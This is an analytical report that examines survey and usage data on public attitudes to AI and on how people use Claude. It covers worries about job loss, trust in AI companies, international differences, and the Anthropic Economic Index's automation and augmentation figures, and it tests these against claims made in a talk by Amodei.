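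In a US survey that Anthropic commissioned, 64% of respondents worried that AI would cause job loss (*Results from the first Anthropic Public Record*, Anthropic, 2026). The figure was 54% among people who use AI at work every day and 70% among people who don't use it at all, so a survey of daily work users alone would have understated the overall figure by ten points.

A study of everyone who uses AI, however rarely, would come closer. How close depends on the share of people who don't use it. The *AI Adoption Report* (2026) from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, found that 45% never used AI at work in November 2025, the month Anthropic's survey began. If the same was true of Anthropic's respondents, non-users accounted for 0.45 × 70 = 31.5 of the 64 points. The other 32.5 points came from the 55% who did use AI, so about 59% of users (32.5 ÷ 0.55) worried about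 job loss, and a users-only sample would understate the public's worry by five points. If we instead use the 38% who never used AI in their everyday lives, the figure for users is 60%.

Leaving out non-users causes an error that interviewing more users does not reduce. That error is more than ten times the margin of error for a random sample of 80,508 people, which is about a third of a percentage point.

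### The Anthropic Public Record

The polling company YouGov put Anthropic's questions to 51,993 people aged 16 and over between November 1 and December 11, 2025. Anthropic published the results on June 12, 2026, five weeks after Amodei's talk.

Anthropic gives a national margin of error of 0.6 points, but that covers only random sampling error. YouGov's respondents belong to an online panel that anyone can join, and people without internet access could not take part. Roser (2026) excluded all such opt-in polls from *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, a comparison of five US polls for the website Our World in Data. He cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew Research Center put the question to a panel it had recruited at random, 3% agreed. A few careless or joking respondents can multiply the figure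 for a rare opinion like that one, but they distort the figure for a fear that most people share much less.

Respondents marked which of 20 possible harms concerned them and rated their worry on a five-point scale. Anthropic counted everyone who was at least "somewhat worried", so the 64% who fear job loss include people who fear it only mildly. Cognitive dependency, in which people become unable to think for themselves, came second at 56%, and misinformation third at 52%. Each of the other harms worried at least a quarter of respondents, but none worried a majority.

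More people feared criminal use, surveillance and terrorism than AI "going rogue", but that ranking may be out of date. By September 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

Amodei attributed much of the public's anxiety about AI to over-reliance on it. The survey supports this claim better than the interviews did, but job loss was still the leading fear in every state.

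Anthropic calls dependency a mostly "anticipatory fear". It asked people how much disruption they would feel if AI became unavailable tomorrow. About a fifth of those who worried about dependency expected significant disruption, compared with about a third of those who didn't. Based on these rounded figures, roughly 57% of the people who expected significant disruption were not worried about dependency. But the question is a poor measure of dependency. A parent who never uses AI may worry about a child relying on it for schoolwork, and an accountant might struggle to work without a tool that hasn't harmed their thinking.

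The fear of job loss was fairly even across the country, as the table shows.

| Group | Worried about job loss from AI |
|---|---|
| All respondents | 64% |
| Use AI at work daily | 54% |
| Do not use AI | 70% |
| Democrats | 67% |
| Republicans | 62% |
| Households with children | 59% |
| Households without children | 66% |
| Iowa (highest state) | 71% |
| Mississippi (lowest state) | 57% |

The true gap between Iowa and Mississippi is probably smaller than the survey results suggest. Most states had about 1,000 respondents, so even if opinion were identical everywhere, the highest and lowest state results would differ by seven or eight points by chance.

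Education mattered more than party. People with postgraduate degrees were nearly ten points more worried about job loss than people with a high school education or less. This fits the interviews, where the most exposed workers also worried most. But education can't explain why daily users worry less, because the heaviest users are disproportionately college graduates. The difference between daily users and everyone else would probably be larger among people with the same education.

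Anthropic suggests that people who use AI at work learn to make it part of their jobs and see its limits. That may be right, but people who dislike AI may avoid it, and a survey taken at one time can't distinguish between these explanations.

The survey also asked how well AI could already do 14 kinds of work. Three quarters of respondents thought AI was at least as good as people at research, but only 44% thought so for service and support, the lowest share of the 14. Amodei had named customer service as the main area where AI replaces workers. Either the public underrates AI at this work, or employers are replacing people with something their customers consider worse.

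Asked to choose three hopes for AI from a list of 17, 48% of respondents chose curing diseases and 36% chose helping people with disabilities. Reducing loneliness and providing therapy came last. Respondents could mark as many harms as they liked, so the percentages don't show whether hope or fear is stronger. For that we need polls that offer both in one question.

### How wording changes the answer

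All five polls in Roser's comparison found more Americans negative than positive about AI. The size of the positive group depends heavily on whether the pollster offers a middle answer. The table shows four of the five polls. The details of the Gallup poll come from Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*.

| Pollster and date (2026) | Question | Negative | In between | Positive |
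|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | More concerned or more excited about AI in daily life? | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup, May | More harm or more good? | Nearly 40% | About half | 9% |
| Quinnipiac, March | More harm or more good? | 55% | — | 34% |
| Ipsos, October | Bad or good for society? | 57% | — | 42% |

The share of Americans who think well of AI can accurately be reported as either 9% or 42%, depending on how the question treats people with mixed feelings. When they can't choose a middle answer, more of them seem to answer favourably than unfavourably, although the questions differ too much for a precise estimate. Most people with strong views are critical of AI. In the Ipsos poll, 17% called it extremely bad for society and 2% extremely good.

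The same poll found people less negative about AI's effect on their own lives. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 50% said AI was good for them personally and 49% said it was bad.

Polls differ on whether public opinion of AI is still getting worse. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) shows a single large jump on a question Pew has asked every year since 2021. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, the first full year in which people could use ChatGPT, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. But Gallup, working with Bentley University, found that the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40% in the past year, after two years of improving attitudes. Perhaps people's feelings about AI settled early while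 their judgment of its effects is still changing.

Answers about the pace of AI are more stable. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and NORC. In that poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast in the US and 8% said too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) adds that 27% thought the pace was about right. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported 63% for too fast, 19% for about right, 2% for too slowly and 16% for "not sure". People without a firm view may therefore choose "about right" or "too slowly" when a poll doesn't offer "not sure", while the share who say "too fast" barely changes.

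Wording affects answers most when the question is about human extinction. In September, 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". In October, 33% told Ipsos that the growth of AI posed a high risk of extinction. In a poll taken around the start of June, 27% of registered voters thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Only 6% of the same voters named AI as one of their two most important issues.

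These results are compatible, because someone can be very concerned about an outcome they think has a one in twenty chance and still tell the next pollster that the risk isn't high. The 73% figure shows how many people take the possibility seriously, but it is weak evidence of how likely they think it is. Voters give it low priority, perhaps because they don't really believe their answer, or because they see nothing a politician could do about it.

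### Age, sex, income and party

Young adults are now among AI's harshest critics. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that they are now as likely as the middle-aged to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, though they were less likely to expect this two years ago.

| Age | Expected fewer US jobs over 20 years, 2024 | Same, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
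| 18–29 | 61% | 73% |
| 30–49 | 66% | 74% |
| 50–64 | 69% | 72% |
| 65 and over | 58% | 63% |

Other pollsters found young adults more negative than older ones. In the Ipsos poll, 65% of adults under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. Nearly half of adults under 30 told Gallup that AI does more harm than good. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes Gen Z, people now in their teens and twenties, as the generation most pessimistic about jobs.

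But older people are more likely to want AI to slow down. YouGov's *More expect artificial intelligence (AI) to affect economy negatively than positively* (2026) found that 28% of adults under 45 thought AI was moving at about the right pace, compared with 18% of older adults. Young people may feel AI's effects on their careers but still be comfortable with new technology in general.

Young adults also complicate the link between using AI and feeling calm about it. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026), 15% of adults under 30 had never used AI, compared with 34% of those aged 65 and over. If using AI were enough to reassure people, young adults should be more positive about it than older people. An employee whose company has provided a useful AI tool is in a better position than a graduate who uses the same tool to apply for jobs that may be disappearing.

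There is less evidence on differences between men and women. A Fox News poll of registered voters found that women were more likely than men to say the use of AI was moving too fast, but men and women use AI to different degrees, which may explain some of the gap.

Within the United States, fear of AI seems to vary little with income. In the Ipsos poll, majorities in every income group saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, and similar majorities saw a high risk that it would increase economic inequality. People in poorer countries are more hopeful about AI, but poorer Americans don't seem optimistic about who will gain from it.

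Anthropic concluded from its survey that AI did not heavily divide Americans by party. Later polls only partly support this. The YouGov poll, which ended on June 1, found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's September poll, the figures were 76% and 54%, a gap of 22 points instead of five. Democrats were also more likely to see a high risk of extinction, by 40% to 24%. President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax" and opposed slowing its development, which may have influenced his supporters' views. However, the two polls used different panels, so part of the change may not be real.

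Democrats are also more likely than Republicans to worry about their own jobs. In a survey of US citizens in February and March, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 41% of workers worried about losing their job or some of their hours because of AI, including half of employed Democrats and 32% of employed Republicans. Concern about jobs in general is far more common, with nearly eight in ten Americans telling Gallup that AI would reduce the number of US jobs over the next decade.

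### Trust and regulation

Anthropic's survey found that only 15% of Americans trust AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. The federal government and international bodies each got 20%, state and local government 19%, and independent experts 43%. Businesses in general did somewhat better in the Gallup poll, where 27% of people trusted them to use AI responsibly. But that question was about companies that use AI, and more people know such companies from their own work.

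Amodei's argument that safety helps sell AI depends on business customers' trust. Those customers can test a model before buying it and sue if it fails. The public can do neither, which may be one reason it trusts AI companies so little.

When Anthropic asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, 47% of respondents included legal liability for companies that cause harm in their top three choices, and 44% included putting safety ahead of growth. Independent watchdogs with real power came next at 29%, followed by slowing development at 27%. The 56% who didn't choose safety over growth don't necessarily prefer growth, since they may have thought three other steps more effective. Similarly, only 27% chose a slowdown, although well over half of Americans say AI is moving too fast when asked only about its pace.

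Liability, the most popular choice, would address the harm to outsiders that customers have little reason to pay to prevent.

Support for regulation is broad but shallower than Anthropic's headline suggests. 71% said that the government should be involved in developing and regulating AI, including 79% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans. But when Anthropic asked about eight specific areas, majorities favored more than a minimal government role only in privacy (56%) and child safety (52%), with liability for harm at 49%. People who used AI daily both at work and at home, about 6% of the population, supported government involvement as much as everyone else, though they trusted AI companies more and were less keen to slow development.

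Independent polls confirm that the public wants some kind of control over AI. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But 63% of voters in the Fox News poll doubted the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, and 39% of adults in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party to handle it well. Amodei hoped that companies and regulators would work together on this, but most Americans trust neither and would rather listen to independent experts.

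Anthropic has a stake in how people read such results, and it chose the questions and the answer options. When it published the Public Record, it reminded readers that it had proposed mandatory safety testing and government power to block dangerous models. It deserves some credit for publishing the figure on trust, which doesn't help its business.

*The AI expectations gap*, an October 2026 study by Anthropic, compares 1,334 of the company's employees with 10,980 US adults. The comparison can show whether the people who build AI expect the same future as the public, but not which group is right. Anthropic's employees see new models before anyone else, which should make their forecasts better. But they also chose to work on AI, and many own shares in the company, so they have reasons to overrate what AI will do.

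### Are people in poorer countries more hopeful?

Among Claude users, North America and South Asia were less than four points apart in their views of AI, but the gap between rich and poor countries is much wider in the general population. In 2025, Pew asked adults in 25 countries whether they were more concerned or more excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. About half of Americans were more concerned, a share only Italy matched, compared with 19% of Indians, a gap of about 31 points, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025).

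The questions differ, so the two gaps can't be compared exactly, but the contrast makes sense. Claude users mostly like AI wherever they live, so a sample of them leaves out the large number of Americans who don't. Sampling only users therefore probably hid most of the gap instead of creating it. Pew's data support Amodei's phrase "much more optimistic" better than her own company's interviews do.

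Other surveys found a similar pattern. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), which covered 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while those in Europe and North America were more nervous. A poll that GZERO Media (2026) described in June found the most negative views of AI's effect on society in the United States and Canada, followed by France, the United Kingdom and Germany. Nigerians were the most positive, ahead of people in Vietnam, India and Brazil.

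Pew surveyed 37 countries in 2026. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports that concern is especially widespread in high-income countries. *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* (Southern, 2026) notes that people there are also more likely than those in middle-income countries to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. But across all 37 countries, more people expected job losses than new jobs, which casts doubt on the idea that most of the world sees AI as an equaliser.

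Many international polls survey people online, which makes their samples less representative in poorer countries. In India, Indonesia and South Africa, for example, people who answer online surveys are more urban, educated and affluent than the rest of the population, as Ipsos acknowledges about its own samples. If these people are also more hopeful about AI, the polls will exaggerate optimism in poorer countries.

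Gallup's survey is a useful check because its World Poll reaches people by telephone or in person, including many who are never online. Gallup ran the survey with Microsoft, which sells AI products. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that positive feelings outnumbered negative ones in 34 of the first 37 countries. According to *Estudio global revela optimismo hacia la IA* (EFE, 2026), an average of 57% of people in those countries had never used AI. The optimism therefore isn't limited to people who use AI or have a good internet connection.

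Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, gives 43% as the typical share of people who use AI daily. That can't be right if 57% have never used it. The two figures add up to 100%, so 43% is almost certainly the share who have ever used it.

People who have never tried AI also have less basis for their optimism. In *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, Gallup's Lau and Nugroho (2026) expected large groups in many countries to have heard of AI without using it, and warned that a question that makes sense in one country may confuse people in another. A Nigerian farmer and a Canadian accountant may mean very different things by "AI" when they say how they feel about it. Pew found that awareness of AI was growing, and that concern was growing with it in some places, so part of the gap may close as the technology spreads.

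The exceptions show that income is only part of the explanation. Negative feelings led in three countries in the Gallup survey, the United States, Egypt and Palestine, and Egypt and Palestine are far from rich. Pablo Diego-Rosell of Gallup told Gault that people who already live with stress and worry may carry those feelings over to AI. He also said that worry about AI "appears to be a uniquely Western phenomenon", citing high levels in the Netherlands, Canada, the United Kingdom, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta. Egypt and Palestine show that this is an overstatement, but it describes the rich countries better than income does.

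South Korea is rich, but only 16% of its people told Pew in 2025 that they were more concerned than excited about AI, the lowest share that Axios reported. This counts against Amodei's remark that parts of Asia share the West's anxiety, at least for South Korea. Low concern doesn't necessarily mean enthusiasm, though. Pew Research Center's *Concern and excitement about AI* (2025) reports that in the typical country 42% of people were equally concerned and excited, and only 16% were mainly excited.

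Indonesia is harder to classify. *Public Opinion* (2026), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, counts Southeast Asian countries among the most optimistic in the world. It reports that more than 80% of people in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore expect AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years. That figure is weak evidence of optimism, because people can expect a profound change and dread it. In YouGov's *AI's rise sparks more caution than optimism across 17 markets*, Indonesians were the most likely to describe themselves as cautious about AI, at 34%, and Singaporeans were also well above the average of 22%. The most optimistic respondents were in Hong Kong, one of the richest places in Asia.

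The results from Egypt, Palestine and Indonesia are further evidence against Amodei's "almost universally" claim. She explains the gap by saying that people in rich countries have more to lose, which fits the American and Canadian results well but does not explain those from South Korea and Hong Kong.

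## Who uses AI and for what: records of use

Surveys show what people say about AI, but the companies that run chatbots also have records of how people use it. Amodei relied on one set of these records, the Anthropic Economic Index, for her claim that AI mostly enables work. The latest Index report at the time of her talk was dated March 24, 2026, and another followed in June.

### From conversations to statistics

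*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) uses a random sample of a million conversations from Claude's chat service between August 4 and 11, 2025. The sample excludes chats that Anthropic's systems had flagged as possible safety violations. The report also uses a million records from the API, which businesses and developers use to build Claude into their own software. Those records came from customers who produced about half of Anthropic's direct API traffic.

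To protect privacy, Claude, rather than the researchers, reads the conversations and answers set questions about each one. The researchers see only totals, and the system withholds any figures for a country, or for one task in a country, that are based on fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five accounts.

Chats are classified partly by the work task they resemble. The tasks come from O*NET, a US government database that lists what people do in each occupation. In November 2025, chats matched more than 3,000 of these tasks. The most common, correcting errors in software, accounted for 6% of chats.

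Claude also classifies how the person worked with it. In "directive" use, the person hands over a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth. In a "feedback loop", the person hands over a task but reports back on the results as needed. Anthropic groups these two as automation. It groups three others as augmentation: "task iteration", in which the person and Claude refine something together; "learning", in which the person asks for an explanation; and "validation", in which the person asks Claude to check their work.

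The invented requests below show how the classification works.

| Request | Closest work task | Manner of use | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shopkeeper asks for a product description in French and uses the answer | Translating documents | Directive | Automation |
| A programmer asks Claude to fix a fault, then pastes in each new error message until the program runs | Correcting errors in software | Feedback loop | Automation |
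| A student asks why a proof works, then asks about the steps that are still unclear | Tutoring students | Learning | Augmentation |
| A journalist works on an article with Claude for ten rounds, changing the angle and the wording | Editing and rewriting copy | Task iteration | Augmentation |

These labels don't show what happened to anyone's job. The shopkeeper may never have paid a translator, so the automated request may have replaced nobody. The journalist's newspaper may have dismissed the editor who used to do this work, but the Index would still count the chat as augmentation. The student's question counts as a tutor's task even if the student never had a tutor.

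The groups are also hard to tell apart. In Anthropic's example of a feedback loop, a user asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. After a few more requests like that, the chat could pass for task iteration. The classification also varies with the version of Claude used. Appel and colleagues had two versions classify the August 2025 chats, and the older one labelled 45% of them as automation, while the newer one labelled 49%.

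### An almost even split in chats

The table shows how the split has changed. The November 2025 figures come from *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, January 2026), and the February 2026 figures come from *Learning curves* (Anthropic, March 2026).

| Data collected | Automation in chats | Augmentation in chats | Automation in API records |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 and January 2025 | 41% | 56% | Not measured |
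| August 2025 | 49% | 47% | 77% |
| November 2025 | 45% | 52% | About 75% |
| February 2026 | No figure in the main text | Slightly higher | Sharply lower |

In August 2025, automation exceeded augmentation in chats for the first time. Appel and colleagues suggested that models had improved, or that people had become more confident about delegating. Three months later, augmentation was ahead again. Anthropic thought new features, such as creating files and remembering earlier conversations, might have encouraged people to work alongside Claude.

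But Anthropic had also changed the model that classified the chats. The automation share fell by four points between August and November, and when both models classified the August chats, their results differed by the same amount. The new classifier may therefore explain some or all of the reversal. Anthropic says that changing models tends to have modest effects, but a four-point shift is also modest. The figures are stronger evidence of a roughly even split since the Index began than of a trend in either direction.

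### Why automation fell on the API

In August 2025, API records looked very different, with 77% showing automation and only 12% augmentation. This is because software often sends the request and uses the answer without a person involved. For example, a company's billing system can pass a customer's question to Claude and send back the reply.

By February 2026 the automated share had dropped sharply. The main text of the March report doesn't explain why, but it describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had grown to a large part of the API sample, which probably contributed. Claude Code splits a task into many small requests, and the Index records each request and its answer separately because nothing in the data links them.

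Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to add a payment page to a website. The tool might send Claude 40 requests to read files, explain what a function does, write code and check it. The developer has delegated the whole job, but a classifier that processes one exchange at a time may label the request for an explanation as learning and the request for a check as validation, or leave a request uncategorized.

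This could lower the measured share of automation. Suppose 1,000 records come from ordinary business software, and 77% of them count as automation. Another 1,000 come from 25 coding sessions like the one above, and Claude labels 40% of those as automation. The combined share is 58.5%, which is 18.5 points lower than for the business software alone, even though all 25 developers handed over their whole task.

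Many records probably ended up in no category. Anthropic reports that augmentation on the API rose only slightly, so if automation fell sharply, the unclassified share must have grown.

The same tools affect the chat figures. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computing and mathematical tasks fell by 18% in chats and rose by 14% on the API. When programmers move their work to Claude Code, the work they delegate most fully no longer appears in the chat sample, so a rise in augmentation in chats doesn't mean that people are delegating less overall. Anthropic expects jobs whose tasks migrate in this way to change sooner.

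### Does AI seldom replace work?

Amodei's phrase "vanishingly small number of cases" could mean several things. If she meant that people rarely hand Claude a whole task, the Index contradicts her, because people did so in almost half of chats and, in the 2025 data, in about three quarters of API records. She may instead have meant that Claude rarely causes people to lose their jobs. The Index can't support that claim because it has no data on hiring, pay or dismissals.

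The slim majority for augmentation covers personal chats and coursework as well as work. Claude classified 46% of the chats in the November 2025 sample as work, 35% as personal and 19% as coursework. A teenager's request for an explanation of photosynthesis counts toward the augmentation share just as much as an engineer's request for comments on a design.

She may have meant that Claude rarely does everything a worker does. That is plausible, since only about 49% of occupations had at least a quarter of their tasks appear in the data by February 2026. But employers can cut jobs long before AI can do all the tasks in them. If AI does one third of a six-person team's work, the employer may decide four people are enough.

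The records offer more support for the exception she named, customer service. Anthropic found that automated help with payments and billing was common on the API, and it rated customer service representatives as more exposed to AI partly for this reason. But businesses also automated plenty of other work. Office and administrative tasks, including drafting email replies and processing invoices, made up 13% of API records in November 2025. Over the next three months, the shares for sales outreach and automated trading each at least doubled.

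People also use AI for work they would otherwise have hired someone to do. In a June 2025 Census Bureau survey, 4.5% of respondents reported doing this, which USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) converts to about 12 million people. Anthropic's data don't record the tutor or translator who missed out on that work, or the person a company never hired. However, Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), which draws on interviews at 58 companies using Claude, describes reduced hiring and few layoffs.

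### How much people delegate

For its June 2026 report, Anthropic sampled conversations every day instead of from a single week. It also compared how much autonomy people gave Claude in ordinary chats and in Claude Code, on a scale from 1 to 5. Autonomy differs from automation because a highly automated task, such as translating a paragraph, can leave Claude little to decide. A request to build a website leaves it a great deal to decide.

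People gave Claude more autonomy in Claude Code than in chat for 26 of the 31 kinds of output compared. The average difference was 0.37 points, and about two thirds of it came from people delegating more of the work on the same kind of task. This was clearest for blog posts and articles, where the median chat took 13 rounds of back-and-forth and the median Claude Code session took a single instruction from a person. Claude Code users also choose Anthropic's most capable models more often, but this doesn't fully explain the difference, which was still 0.26 points among conversations that used the mid-range Sonnet models.

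A product's design therefore seems to affect how much people delegate to it, and Anthropic reports rapid growth in the products where people delegate most. An Index that covered only chats would increasingly understate delegation.

Another result fits Amodei's description better. Anthropic compared work conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations with those from the worst-paid third. In the better-paid group, Claude produced 1.34 times as much text per turn, and people took 1.53 times as many turns. Claude did more work without people doing less, which Anthropic considers closer to augmenting labour than displacing it. This is reasonable evidence about how people with jobs use Claude, but employers may still need fewer workers if each produces more.

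In the March report, people who had signed up at least six months earlier were more likely to refine work with Claude and less likely to hand it over outright. Their conversations succeeded about five percentage points more often, by Claude's assessment, and about four points more often after Anthropic adjusted for the task, model, country and type of use. They may have learned to use Claude better, or people who got poor results may have given up before reaching six months.

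### What Claude users expect for their own jobs

The June report also included the first results from the Anthropic Economic Index Survey of Claude users, which began in April 2026. Anthropic linked each respondent's answers to a random sample of up to 20 of their sessions from mid-May to early June. It excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions, which left about 9,700 people. Roughly 30% of them worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of US workers, and 23% were managers, compared with 7% of US workers.

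Almost six in ten of these users expected AI to be able to do a larger share of their work within a year, and more than a third expected it to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks.

Only 10% thought they were likely to lose their own job in that time. When Anthropic asked why, 38% of this group mentioned AI, so fewer than 4% of all respondents both expected to lose their job and gave AI as a reason. The 10% is slightly below the normal yearly rate of job loss in the United States. But people in such secure occupations probably face a lower risk than most workers, so the figure may still reflect unusual worry.

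Respondents were much more pessimistic about junior colleagues. More than a third thought there was a greater than 60% chance that a junior colleague would lose their job within a year. Part of the gap may exist because some respondents estimated the chance that at least one of their junior colleagues would lose their job. For a manager with ten junior colleagues who each have a 10% risk, that chance is 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). However, most people also have several colleagues at their own level, and respondents worried less about them.

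Early-career workers were the most concerned about losing their jobs. They also reported that AI could do more of their work, with people in their first year putting the share about ten percentage points higher than people with at least 15 years of experience. When asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often named work that requires judgment and an understanding of context. The most experienced were especially likely to mention building trust and managing people. These workers' beliefs match Amodei's prediction that interpersonal skills will become more valuable, but the prediction is less reassuring for people who haven't yet had time to build up such experience.

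People who delegated more to AI, measured by the automated share of their sessions, were more likely to expect it to have a positive effect on their pay, job security and chances of finding a new job. They were also more hopeful about the meaning, autonomy and human contact in their work. The differences were largest for pay and finding a new job.

This may be partly because enthusiasts delegate more. Anthropic couldn't rule this out, although the result hardly changed when it accounted for how long people had used Claude, a rough measure of enthusiasm. Heavy delegators may also already benefit more from AI. Overall, 57% of respondents said AI had made their skills more valuable, and people who delegated more were more likely to say so. Their position at work may matter too, since a business owner who hands tasks to Claude keeps the savings, while an employee who does the same may be showing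 their employer how to get the work done without them.

In the earlier interviews, by contrast, the people who reported the largest gains in speed worried most about their jobs. Delegating a task is different from doing it faster. Both studies also compared people at one point in time, so neither shows whether someone who starts delegating more will become more hopeful.

Across all respondents, 68% said they learned more with AI, and heavy delegators were about as likely to say so as other users. Anthropic warns that people's skills can erode even while they feel they are learning, so their answers are weak evidence against Amodei's worry about over-reliance.

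The survey also complicates her account of hope in poorer countries. Respondents there were more concerned than those in richer countries about themselves and their colleagues losing jobs, and the share of their work they reported AI could already do was about ten percentage points higher. In the interviews, people in poorer regions had been less likely to raise jobs as a concern. The survey and interviews may differ because the survey asked about losing a job for any reason, and insecure work was common in many poorer countries long before AI.

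### Where people use Claude

To compare countries of different sizes, Anthropic calculates a usage index:

**usage index = country's share of Claude use ÷ country's share of working-age population**

An index of 1 means that a country's share of Claude chats equals its share of the working-age population in the countries counted. In August 2025, the United States had 21.6% of chats and about 6% of that population, so its index was 3.6. Israel had the highest index, at 7.0, followed by Singapore at 4.6. India's was 0.27 and Nigeria's was 0.2. Per person of working age, Americans therefore had about 13 times as many chats with Claude as Indians and 18 times as many as Nigerians.

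National income accounts for about 70% of the variation between countries in Claude use per person. On average, a country with twice the income per working-age person has about 60% more use per person. Other likely factors include internet access and the number of office jobs.

Amodei was therefore right that use is unequal around the world, and the gap has widened slightly. The 20 countries with the highest use per person accounted for 48% of population-adjusted use in February 2026, up from 45% in the previous report. The adjustment lets a small country count for as much as a large one, so these figures are not shares of all chats. Inside the United States, the share of the ten states with the highest use fell from 40% to 38% over the same period. But the convergence has slowed, and Anthropic now estimates that use per person would take five to nine years to become roughly equal across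 the states, up from two to five.

Amodei said people in developing countries hope AI will be an equaliser. For that to happen, they will have to use AI much more than they now use Claude. Appel and colleagues found that people in countries with low use were more likely to hand whole tasks to Claude, and less likely to collaborate with it, than people in countries with high use, even after allowing for differences in the kinds of task.

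The index is an imperfect measure of who uses AI. It counts conversations, so one very busy account can outweigh hundreds of occasional users. Abuse may also inflate it. Utah had the second-highest index of any US state or district in August 2025, but an investigation found that a notable part of its traffic looked like possible coordinated abuse.

It also covers only Claude, whose users in poorer countries are not typical of AI users there. More than half of Claude use in India was for coding, compared with about a third worldwide. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), an independent study of conversations in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, found that 55–64% were personal and that coursework was about as common as work. People in India and Brazil asked about health, people in Pakistan translated between Urdu and English, and people in Nigeria and Pakistan asked religious questions. Anthropic's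 records for India are therefore much more informative about software developers than about how most Indians use AI.

### Sex, education, income and race

Amodei said AI users are generally college-educated, that more of them are men than women, and that wealth and race play a part.

Only 12% of respondents to Anthropic's linked survey were women, which strongly supports her claim about sex, at least for regular Claude users. Women's share of all Claude users may be higher, because the sample included only people who used Claude regularly and answered the survey. Compared with men in similar occupations, the women surveyed had an automated share of sessions 7.3 percentage points lower, and they more often refined work with Claude over several rounds.

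OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, from September 2025, reported that the gap between men and women among ChatGPT's users was shrinking. According to The Hustle's *Most people use ChatGPT for ‘practical guidance’*, men's share of users fell from 80% when ChatGPT launched in 2022 to 48%. *How People Use ChatGPT* notes that company reports rely on inferred demographics, so the exact figure is uncertain. Even so, Amodei's statement was probably out of date for ChatGPT's users by the time she made it, though it seems to hold for her own company's product.

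The evidence on education and income is firmer. In June 2025, 57% of respondents to the Census Bureau survey that USAFacts describes said that someone in their household had used AI in the previous two months. The figure rose from 40.2% in households with incomes under $25,000 to 76.7% in those with at least $150,000. It was 29.6% for people who hadn't finished high school, 46.1% for those with only a high school diploma, and 55.8% for people with some college or an associate degree. These figures overstate individual use because a household counts even if only one member used AI. They support Amodei's claim that use is higher among people with more education and income, but nearly half of people with only a high school diploma also lived in a household where someone had used AI.

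The Index reports don't break down their main findings by race, and a user's race is seldom clear from a conversation. The reports therefore provide no support for that part of her statement.

Comparisons between groups also leave out much of the variation in AI use. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked a nationally representative sample of Americans which tasks they used AI for. They described adoption as "widespread but shallow" because workers in many occupations used AI, but in most of those occupations fewer than half did. Two accountants with the same degree and salary may differ more in their use of AI than the average accountant and the average nurse do.

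In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 53% of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% said they used it daily.

### How far outsiders can check the figures

Bick and colleagues also criticise the use of chat records to study occupations, having found that analyses of these records tend to assign too many conversations to general activities that many occupations share. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) notes that companies also match chats to jobs differently, with Anthropic using specific O*NET tasks and Microsoft and OpenAI using broader work activities from the same database.

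More specific task labels still don't identify who is using Claude. Managers made up 23% of the people in Anthropic's linked survey, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. Anthropic suggests that managers may use Claude for tasks other than management, so anyone relying on task labels alone could easily underestimate how many managers use it.

A broader complaint is that nobody outside the companies can check their numbers. Guo's MIT Technology Review article, *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, describes the AI Observatory, a project that tries to provide an alternative. Anka Reuel of Stanford, who leads the project with Shayne Longpre, said "there is no independent source to corroborate" the companies' reports. Researchers from Stanford, MIT and other institutions combined seven existing datasets of conversations that people had agreed to share. The collection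 has 24,521 conversations from 2023 to 2025 between about 5,000 users and 52 models, including Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini.

Longpre said that "no single company report tells the whole story", and Guo added that such reports tend to miss subtle differences between a company's own models and even within a single model. Reading only part of a report can also mislead. Someone who sees only the Index's breakdown by occupation could easily conclude that people use Claude mainly for their jobs, although more than half of the chats in the November 2025 sample were personal or for coursework.

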